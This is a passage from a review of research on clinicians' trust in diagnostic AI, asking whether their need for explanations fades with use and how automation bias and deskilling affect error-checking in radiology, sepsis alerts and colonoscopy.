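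Showing drivers a range of possible earnings raised their trust in the tool, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that it would lower trust by making errors more visible. More detailed estimates and cautious wording also made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. A range shows how much confidence to place in an estimate, but not the reasons for it. Clinicians might similarly value an honest statement of uncertainty for each patient even after they lose interest in the AI's reasons.

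Drivers' trust followed perceived accuracy in real work, which makes it more plausible that clinicians' trust would too. But a driver learns the result at the end of a shift, and nearly everyone in the other experiments either learned the answers or could check at least some of them. Clinicians often get no such feedback. Ahn and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback judged a model's reliability by how often it agreed with them. If clinicians do the same, their trust will rise when they and the software make the same error.

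The experiments also cover only the beginning of a clinician's experience with a diagnostic AI. The 216 images in the experiments by Peters and Scharlau are about a week's work for a chest radiologist. The software in several experiments was also much less accurate than a mostly correct diagnostic AI, so participants saw errors often. A radiologist might see one serious miss in a month, and a 20-case experiment can't show how she reacts to it after thousands of correct results.

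The results from students and online workers are probably most useful for predicting the direction in which clinicians' trust will change. Visible errors should lower trust more than successes raise it, and trust should become steadier with experience, but the size of these effects could be quite different for people who are responsible for patients. Most of the researchers decided which participants would see explanations, so they could not observe whether people stopped asking for them.

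Clinicians know medicine, so they can judge a system by its reasoning from the first day. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a study of a tool called AICare with nine senior and seven junior clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their trust in the tool averaged 5.2 out of 7, and it grew when they could confirm that the factors behind a prediction matched what they knew about the disease. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The researchers see an advantage in letting clinicians separate their confidence from the model's accuracy. But the added confidence may not help patients, since it could make clinicians less likely to reconsider a wrong diagnosis.

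## What clinicians report after months or years with a system

If a good track record replaces explanations, clinicians should want fewer of them after years with a mostly correct AI than they did at the start. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed people after four months to four years of use, and two teams interviewed hospital staff both before and after the software arrived. No study seems to have followed the same clinicians from their first day into their fourth year.

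### Four years with chest X-ray AI

The eleven Thai radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed had used the AI daily for four years, longer than any other group in these studies. Some of what they described matches the argument's prediction. One said, "We know which findings it's good or weak at." The researchers report that the radiologists rechecked the findings the AI often got wrong and moved faster through cases where it was reliable. Trust also seemed to depend on the AI's record, since a radiologist with 24 years in the specialty tended to trust it on findings where she knew it was very accurate.

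The radiologists still wanted explanations, though. They considered a heat map and a confidence level for each finding the most essential features. One said the heat map boosted his confidence because he could see what the AI had seen. Another relied mainly on the heat map and cared little about the confidence level. Radiologists who form their own diagnosis before consulting the AI can use the heat map to see where to look again, which they need to know for each new film however well they know the software.

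Some clinicians wanted more than their software gave them. One radiologist would have trusted it more if it could explain how it reached its answer. Others wanted it to distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass, or to consider the patient's history before suggesting tuberculosis. Another wanted to know roughly how accurate the model was and what it was good and bad at. Four years of daily use had evidently not taught her this, which is unsurprising because radiologists see few of the software's misses.

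The radiologists did not want to understand the model's internal workings, and one said it was enough to know "where the answers come from". Many wanted to look at the original film before seeing the AI's marks, and to be able to switch the heat map on and off. One was annoyed when the software produced a separate heat map for every tiny finding. A radiologist with these preferences might open few heat maps and still object if the hospital removed them.

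They also wanted a quick way to report errors from within the reading software, especially recurring ones such as misread nipple shadows, a request that would make little sense to a newcomer. One radiologist said that software which keeps misreading the same obvious things feels unreliable. She recognised these errors at once and no longer needed them explained, but she had no way to get them fixed.

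These interviews show that radiologists can still want explanations after four years of use, but not whether they want them less than they did at first. Each radiologist gave one interview of 20 to 30 minutes, and nobody had recorded what they wanted in their first week. The interviewers asked specifically about heat maps, confidence information and ways to report errors, which may have inclined the radiologists to call these features useful. Only radiologists with at least three years' use could take part, which excluded anyone who had stopped using the system earlier. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also interviewed ten AI developers, and one of the firmest statements of the need for explanations, that radiologists "need to know why it flags something", came from a developer.

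Shin, Lee and colleagues surveyed doctors at a Korean hospital 16 months after it began running AI on all adult chest X-rays (*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 2023). Of the 91 respondents, 13 were radiologists. When asked which outputs they mainly consulted, 69% chose the location of the lesion, about half chose the overall abnormality score, and 25% chose the score for each lesion.

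More than 80% of the doctors preferred the newer version of the software, which had added the separate scores and could detect nine types of lesion instead of three. Most of them therefore preferred a version with more detail, even though they didn't mainly consult that detail, but the extra lesion types may explain the preference. The location is both part of the answer, because it tells doctors where the nodule is, and the simplest explanation of why the software flagged the film. Doctors might keep looking at it for either reason.

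### Sepsis alerts after the first months

Some clinicians report little interest in why a system produced a particular output. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at an American community hospital. TREWS computes a patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. When the interviews began in 2018, the emergency department had used TREWS for 11 months and the other wards for six.

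None of the 20 clinicians fully understood how TREWS worked. Some assumed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it had learned patterns of risk from past patients. Some were curious about it but did not think knowing its logic for an individual patient would change their decisions. One doctor said that knowing it was a machine-learning tool that did data mining would be "more than enough". Henry and colleagues had expected clinicians to see the lack of explanation as a barrier.

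The clinicians' trust came from watching how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patients, from recommendations by colleagues and department heads, and from studies of its performance. They still wanted some information about the system as a whole. An emergency doctor wanted to know which patients' data the developers had used to build and test it, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Another clinician wanted to know the creators' motivation, because using the tool meant applying their judgement. In Lee and See's terms, the clinicians had little interest in process but a good deal in performance and purpose.

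This is weak evidence that demand fades, because nobody had interviewed these clinicians before they used TREWS, and they may never have wanted case-level explanations. They could also check an alert by looking for symptoms at the bedside, since the hospital's version, at the clinicians' request, waited for a sign of organ damage before it sent one. Lack of time probably mattered as well. Henry and colleagues found that competing demands limited how far clinicians could explore features such as the importance of each factor, and people who have no time to open an explanation may still benefit from one.

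Most of the alerts were also incorrect. In a later evaluation at five hospitals, TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated turned out to be sepsis. The clinicians were comparing TREWS with the previous alert, which they remembered as imprecise and repetitive. Their trust shows that people can value a system that is often wrong if it is better than what they had before.

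Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians at Duke University Hospital, starting four months after the launch of a system called Sepsis Watch. The system gave a risk level without reasons. Nurses monitored the risk levels in an app and telephoned the emergency physician about high-risk patients. The nurses said their trust had grown as they watched the system correctly identify patients with sepsis. The physicians trusted it less, and some said they needed to know why and how it had made a prediction. One nurse recalled physicians asking why a patient was high-risk when they "don't look septic here", which she could not answer from the app.

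The programme had been running equally long for both groups, but they had seen different parts of its record. The nurses followed all the patients in the app, and the project team sent them data on the programme's success. The physicians mostly encountered it through telephone calls, often about patients they were already treating, and one remembered two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call. Months of use are therefore a poor measure of how much a clinician knows about a system. The groups also differed in that physicians made the diagnosis and were responsible for it, and only one of the seven had helped to develop the programme, compared with three of the eight nurses.

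One physician noticed that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, and inferred that the model gave great weight to the order itself, which only showed that the physician had already thought of infection. Experience had given this physician a rough explanation of the system and a reason to trust it less. Several physicians asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had caught. This would have helped them judge the system's track record, but it would not have explained any single prediction.

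### A department where explanations seemed unimportant

The strongest support for the claim that clinicians' need for explanations fades comes from one hospital department in Sweden. Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, interviewed 12 people there about software that marks possible abnormalities, such as blood clots in the lungs. They conclude that the black-box problem seemed "relatively unimportant" to the staff, whose trust appeared to have grown because the software performed consistently and reliably. The software also seems to have been mostly correct, as one technologist said that it very rarely flagged a false finding.

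This conclusion, like Rahman and colleagues' forecast, appears in the discussion and not among the findings. Nilsen and colleagues sorted what the staff told them into nine topics, including decision-making, training and work routines, and none is about explanations. The staff may not have raised the subject because nobody asked them about it. They had volunteered for the interviews, and the researchers acknowledge that enthusiasts may have been more likely to volunteer. Four of the 12 interviewees were technologists, who take images but do not diagnose from them.

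One radiologist said the department had also tested the software on between a hundred and a thousand of its own cases before introducing it, so staff could start with a record of its performance that someone else had compiled. Another described reading scans in parallel with the AI and gaining trust when their readings matched, though both can make the same error.

*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative research, summarises a 2022 study that included 500 hours of observation in three radiology departments, which used AI to diagnose breast cancer, classify lung nodules and estimate bone age. All the tools were highly accurate, but only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer engaged with theirs. The researchers concluded that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for clinicians to engage with AI. The other radiologists may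 not have known how accurate their tools were, in which case they had no track record to judge them by.

### Interviews before and after the software arrived

Only interviews both before and after long use can show whether clinicians' explanation needs change. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*. They interviewed 16 radiology staff in Glasgow before their hospitals introduced software that flags chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer, so that radiologists can report those first. They interviewed 14 of the same people again at least five months after the software arrived.

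Before the launch, most of the staff expected the software to raise too many false alarms, and the radiologists and radiographers predicted that they would accept some. Afterwards they reported that it did raise too many, and few found the number acceptable. Their misjudgment of their own reaction is a reason for caution about any forecast from clinicians who have not yet used a system, including a forecast that they will need fewer explanations later.

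The radiologists had also become confident in disagreeing with the software. One had found several cancers that it missed and wanted to see it spend two or three months "picking up cancers that I wasn't". Like the physicians at Duke, this radiologist wanted a better track record. Another said that the software sometimes wrongly flagged the hila, the areas where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs, in young people. Without the AI, this radiologist would have called those films normal. Now the disagreement created a need for more information, so the radiologist saved the films and asked a colleague to look.

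*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period at a hospital in Brisbane. It draws on 43 interviews about software that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. Some took place in the year before the software arrived, some during an eight-week introduction, and the rest in a phase the researchers place 12 months after deployment. Only nine people gave more than one interview, so differences between the phases partly reflect different interviewees.

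The staff were curious and willing at first. Their trust fell as the software was introduced and they met false alarms, inconsistent results and many extra images. One registrar (a doctor training in radiology) was unsure what the "pictures with circles" were for. In the last phase, some clinicians used the software as a second check. One consultant looked for nodules first and then compared the results, and another wrote the report before looking at the AI's output and rarely changed the report afterwards. Other clinicians ignored the software. Staff were also asking for regular training in AI by then, and one consultant suggested monthly sessions on AI cases.

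Neither team studied software that its users regarded as mostly correct, so their results do not test the argument under the conditions it assumes. They do show that use can lower trust as well as raise it. They also suggest a second reason that demand for explanations could fall. Radiologists may stop opening explanations because they think the software is mostly right or because they have decided it is clutter, and a count of opened explanations would not distinguish between the two.

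### Requests that follow disagreement

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes, case by case, when clinicians asked for more explanation during 18 months of developing the Norwegian software for predicting cerebral palsy. It does not cover long routine use. Three clinicians tested the software on nine infants and could see each prediction only after deciding on further treatment.

For the first infant, the software gave a risk of 1%, which matched the clinicians' conclusion, and they shrugged and asked for nothing. The second infant also scored 1%, but this troubled Hanne because the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned another examination. She then asked for the first time whether she could see what the model had seen. For the third infant, whose total risk was 8%, the team had its graph of five-second windows ready. The graph rose in the last 30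 seconds. Hanne and a colleague watched that part again and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The software gave a risk of 76%, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. The paper does not report whether the infant later developed the condition, so it is unclear whether the graph led to a better decision.

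The clinicians first asked for an explanation when the software's estimate differed from their own impression, as the HIV clinician in Wu and colleagues' study had expected to do. But once they had the graph, they also used it for infants on whom they broadly agreed with the software. That may not last in routine work. The clinicians saw only nine predictions and met the developers after each one to give feedback, which would make anyone pay attention to the graph. They never demanded a detailed account of how the model worked.

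*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for an American network, using AI that marks suspected bleeding. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

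Low trust in the AI when it disagrees with a radiologist can be well calibrated. When most of a system's alerts are false, a radiologist who sees no bleeding is usually right to overrule it. Only 32% of respondents agreed that the AI identified most cases of bleeding, and only 18.5% found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. Many blamed calcium deposits and image artefacts for the false alarms. If the AI were more accurate than the radiologists, this distrust would waste most of its value, because it could confirm their decisions but almost never correct them. The respondents did not think it was that accurate.

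The survey had no question about explanations, but some respondents wanted the suspected bleed marked more precisely, and 20% wanted more feedback or training. Del Gaizo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that conflicting alerts may need clearer locations, confidence information or other explanations to influence radiologists usefully. Fewer false alarms might help more, since an explanation of a false alarm still takes time to read.

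### Whether needs fade or change in kind

Long-term users in these studies show little interest in how the model works, but the Swedish mammography survey found the same among newcomers, so this is weak evidence that the need for explanation fades with use. The need for reassurance about familiar outputs, such as another mark on a nipple shadow, seems most likely to fade. The clinicians who used TREWS may have gone through a similar change, but without earlier interviews it is impossible to know.

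Other needs seem to persist. The Thai radiologists still wanted to see where the AI had found something, how confident it was, and how accurate it was for each finding. Physicians at Duke wanted reasons when a patient did not look ill. These needs arise from individual patients or from facts that daily use does not teach well, so it makes sense that an AI's record of accuracy would not remove them.

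The evidence for new needs is mixed. Clinicians must have worked with a system before they ask to report its recurring errors or to see cases that a doctor missed and the AI caught. But they can want performance data from the start. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched Danish psychologists use invented patient records to try a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient. As one would expect of newcomers, the psychologists valued displays of the model's uncertainty and of the factors for and against each prediction. They also asked for continuing evaluation data to maintain their trust. Long-term users may therefore want much the same system-level information as newcomers, only in more detail, such as accuracy for a finding they have learned to doubt.

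On balance, the reports fit a change in the kind of explanation clinicians want better than a general decline in their need for explanation. The longest-serving users still had many requests. Where clinicians seemed indifferent, it was mostly to the logic of single outputs, in settings where they could check the patient or had little time. This judgement is tentative because the studies with a baseline involved software that users found unreliable, and the reports about more reliable software have no baseline. Even recent studies tend to end early. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a programme that uses AI to sort chest X-rays, took place during early implementation and could not capture how doctors' views might change with prolonged use.

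Clinicians may also be unaware of how their habits have changed. A radiologist can sincerely call heat maps essential yet seldom open them, or wrongly believe that she still rechecks the AI's weak findings as carefully as she did in her first year. Only four of the 65 teleradiologists agreed that they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly after the AI had labelled it negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that radiologists may be reluctant to admit this, and that only studies of their behaviour could show how common it is.

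## Automation bias and the decline of checking

Step 5 of the argument is that neither clinicians nor patients lose anything important when a good track record replaces explanations. That would be false if clinicians who trusted a system also stopped checking its output, and so missed errors they would have caught in their first year of using it. Clinicians' own reports can't settle whether this happens, but experimenters can measure it.

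Automation researchers distinguish commission errors from omission errors, a distinction that *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as reporting a nodule because the software marked a healthy patch of lung. An omission error is failing to act because the automation raised no alarm. Complacency, which can lead to both, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so a radiologist who checks less because her software has improved is not necessarily complacent.

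### Why people check less

Attention is limited, so checking a reliable system takes time from other tasks. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 volunteers, who supervised an automated system that detected faults on simulated engine gauges and had to step in when it missed one. Twenty-four also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. For some of these 24, the automation caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and for the others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

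After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths among those whose automation varied in reliability. The 16 volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught failures efficiently under both conditions. Constant reliability therefore reduced checking only when other work competed for attention, as it does for a radiologist with many films to read and phone calls to answer. However, the sessions totaled only two hours, and the volunteers were not responsible for patients.

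Checking also catches errors less often as a system improves. If software is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician notices 80% of the errors she checks, she catches one error for every 25 cases checked. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, she catches one for every 125. Even without knowing these figures, she can feel that most of her checking achieves nothing.

Seeing the system fail can counteract the decline in checking. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They warned one group that the aid could be wrong, and let the other group experience some wrong diagnoses during training. The group that had experienced failures looked at more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, but neither group looked at all of it. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about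 a fifth of the participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least.

A radiologist's daily work gives her some of this training with false alarms, but much less with misses.

Rare errors are also harder to see, even for someone who is looking for them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The original radiologists, who had read these mammograms among thousands of normal ones, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer. Three other radiologists read only the selected mammograms, without being told how many showed cancer, and recalled 81%. They also recalled many more healthy women, so their specificity was 67% instead of 98%.

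Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common on their list and became readier to recall. It may also have mattered that they had no earlier images for comparison and that a false alarm in a study harms nobody. But the result fits a broader pattern. Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. The same is probably true of an AI's errors, though Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured how well radiologists find cancers, not how well they find the software's mistakes.

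### When checking less does harm

Whether patients are worse off depends on how many errors the AI makes as well as how often clinicians check it. Suppose a clinician uses an AI on 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 50 of them, and she catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks. If she checks 90% of all cases, including 90% of those the AI gets wrong, she catches 50 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36 errors and misses 14. The table shows how these results change if her checking or the AI changes.

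| Situation | AI errors | Cases checked | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use | 50 | 90% | 36 | 14 |
| She checks less | 50 | 30% | 12 | 38 |
| She checks less, and the AI improves | 10 | 30% | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| She checks as before, and the AI improves | 10 | 90% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| She checks less, but where the AI is weak | 50 | 30% | 32 | 18 |

If the clinician checks less and the AI doesn't improve, nearly three times as many errors get through, and she may feel no different about her work. If the AI also improves to 10 errors, fewer get through than at the start, even though she is much less careful. If it made about 18 errors, the same number would get through as at the start. With the improved AI, going back to checking 90% of cases would catch about five more errors but take 600 more checks, which may not be the best use of her time.

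The last row assumes that the 30% of cases she checks contain 80% of the AI's errors. Targeting checks this way is the best argument for checking less, and the Thai radiologists described doing this. But she can target only the weaknesses she has learned, which are mostly the frequent and visible ones.

She can also keep checking less after it has stopped being reasonable. If an update raises the improved AI's errors from 10 back to 50, she lets 38 through until she notices the change. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to good performance may overlook changes after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

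Less checking can coincide with better results. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would reveal missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). However, the protocol specified where to reduce readings, so the trial tested a planned reduction rather than the gradual decline that comes with familiarity.

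Eye-tracking gives a similar result for individual readers. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Less time spent looking at an image therefore isn't evidence of complacency. Any harm should appear in cases where the AI is wrong.

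### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most resembles a clinician discovering that a system is usually right. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

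The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Clinical experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

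The ten correct suggestions misled the radiologists about how accurate the system would be. After seeing them, an ideal learner with no prior opinion would estimate a 92% chance that the next suggestion was correct, but only 70% of the next 40 were. A system that is right 70% of the time would begin with ten correct suggestions in only about 3% of cases, so the radiologists had some reason to expect better. Clinicians face the same situation when software that has performed well for years gets worse.

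But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much these affected responses to the wrong ones. Radiologists might have followed wrong suggestions just as often from the first case. None of them read the mammograms without suggestions either, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how often radiologists are misled. They might be more careful with real patients, but 12 errors in 40 cases also gave them many more chances to notice a problem than they would have in a normal week. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled by a system they have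 just seen succeed, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

The results by radiologists' experience do not show the effect of familiarity with the system, because all three groups saw only 50 of its suggestions. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who come to trust an AI could "stop critically engaging" with its results. Their experiment did not test this prediction about long use.

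Part of the effect may not be specific to machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. In another trial in his review, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Because all the physicians had taken the training, the trial can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that knowing about AI's weaknesses did not fully protect them.

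A study of brain scans has a better comparison. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each reader examined the same 20 scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The researchers first showed them five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust. The AI gave at least one false alarm on ten of the 20 scans.

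The AI's false alarms strongly affected the three inexperienced readers, who had at most a year of neuroradiology. They rated the locations of these false alarms as "certainly normal" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it. Among the three moderately experienced readers, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among the three most experienced readers, the number stayed at 19.

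Experts resisted the false alarms in this study but followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. Three readers per group are too few to establish why, but the difference between the tasks may be the reason. A neuroradiologist can look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement with no single spot to check. Malignancy scores and marked nodules differed in the same way, which suggests that a good track record is most dangerous when the output is hard to verify.

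The AI also helped all three groups read faster, by 24% on average, and the inexperienced readers went from finding 69% of the aneurysms to finding all of them. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this could be chance. If a missed aneurysm is much worse than an unnecessary scan, these readers may have been right to follow the AI more than the more experienced readers did.

Two of the readers said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them. An observer who counted their follow-up scans would mistake this legal caution for automation bias.

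Forming an opinion first may protect clinicians from automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents classified 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with the AI's output and their own first answers, and changed only 9.7% of their 2,230 classifications. The changes brought them somewhat closer to an expert panel. But the 9.7% includes cases where the AI gave them no reason to change, and the researchers had not planted any errors, so it isn't comparable with the 80% error rate among inexperienced readers in the German and Dutch experiment.

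Measures that make people think before accepting AI advice may become less effective over time. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such measures within single sessions. People who see the same prompt every day may learn to respond to it without thinking. For example, a radiologist who has to enter her own reading first could start to enter "normal" on every film and wait for the software to correct her.

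There are signs of automation bias in ordinary work, but they are only staff impressions. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a small number of cancer-care staff said they had seen colleagues accept an AI's output because clicking through was easier than verifying it. One thought younger colleagues were more easily influenced.

### Missing what the software does not mark

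Kim and colleagues did not test cases in which the AI missed an aneurysm. Many readers in their study worried little about such misses and trusted that the developers had optimised the software to make very few. Clinicians who know that an AI has a good track record are likely to feel the same.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested for automation bias in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with commercial AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The typical reader detected 10 of these 14 cancers (71%) without the AI and between five and six (39%) with it.

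These readers had already shown that they could see most of these cancers. With the AI, they also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47), which fits the idea that they searched less. But this difference is only about 6% and seems too small to account for the whole loss.

Some of the loss may come from readers becoming less willing to recall anyone, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI had also wrongly flagged 14 healthy women, and readers cleared more of them with the AI than without it (39% against 21%).

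When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their study radiologists an AI in a second session, the results also moved towards the AI's own settings. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. After seeing the AI's output, the second reader dropped 102 suspicions, 32 of them in women who had cancer, and added only four. After discussing their cases, the two readers recalled 16 women with cancer whom they had missed without AI, but missed 39 whom they had recalled without it. The average time for both readings of a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13.

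The lack of a mark therefore influenced radiologists much more than a mark did, at least in a set of cases with so much cancer. Relying on the lack of a mark could be sensible for a radiologist whose software has a good record on negative results, but it is harmful in the few cases where she saw something and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and their readers had little experience using AI. If people react this way after a few dozen cases, years of good results may strengthen the reaction, or readers may learn which cancers the software misses and look for them. None of these experiments followed readers long enough to find out.

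### Detection without the software

Clinicians who check less may also lose some of the skill that makes checking useful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that began using AI to mark polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

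Before they started using AI, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 colonoscopies on days without AI. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that people who are used to the AI's help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

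The fall in detection rates could have other explanations, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, on a somewhat different mix of patients. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

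Another figure in the study also points to a cause other than lost skill. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, still less than they had found before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI, which would explain why both rates fell. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy hardly changed.

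A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after it. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

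In the Norwegian trial, the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian trial therefore probably rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate among its own endoscopists, but not a smaller one. The two figures also measure different things, because only the Polish one includes small adenomas.

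Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss may be a temporary habit that disappears once they stop using the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to lose anything, since it did not improve their detection even while they used it.

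Neither explanation offers much reassurance to a hospital that plans to keep its software, because its clinicians, like the Polish endoscopists, will use AI regularly and need their own skill when it fails. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that endoscopists may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. A fair reading is that routine use might lower unaided detection for some clinicians, but the best evidence so far does not show a lasting effect.

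If skill does decline, explanations also become less useful, because a clinician who can no longer judge the image can only go by how plausible the explanation sounds. In the earlier example, a clinician who still checked 90% of cases but caught only half of the errors among them would miss about 28 of the 50 errors instead of 14.

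## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the remaining errors

When clinicians stop looking at explanations, any harm to patients depends on whether the explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians both right and wrong advice with different kinds of explanation. So far, explanations have done more to make people accept right answers than to make them reject wrong ones.

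### Heat maps that highlighted the wrong thing

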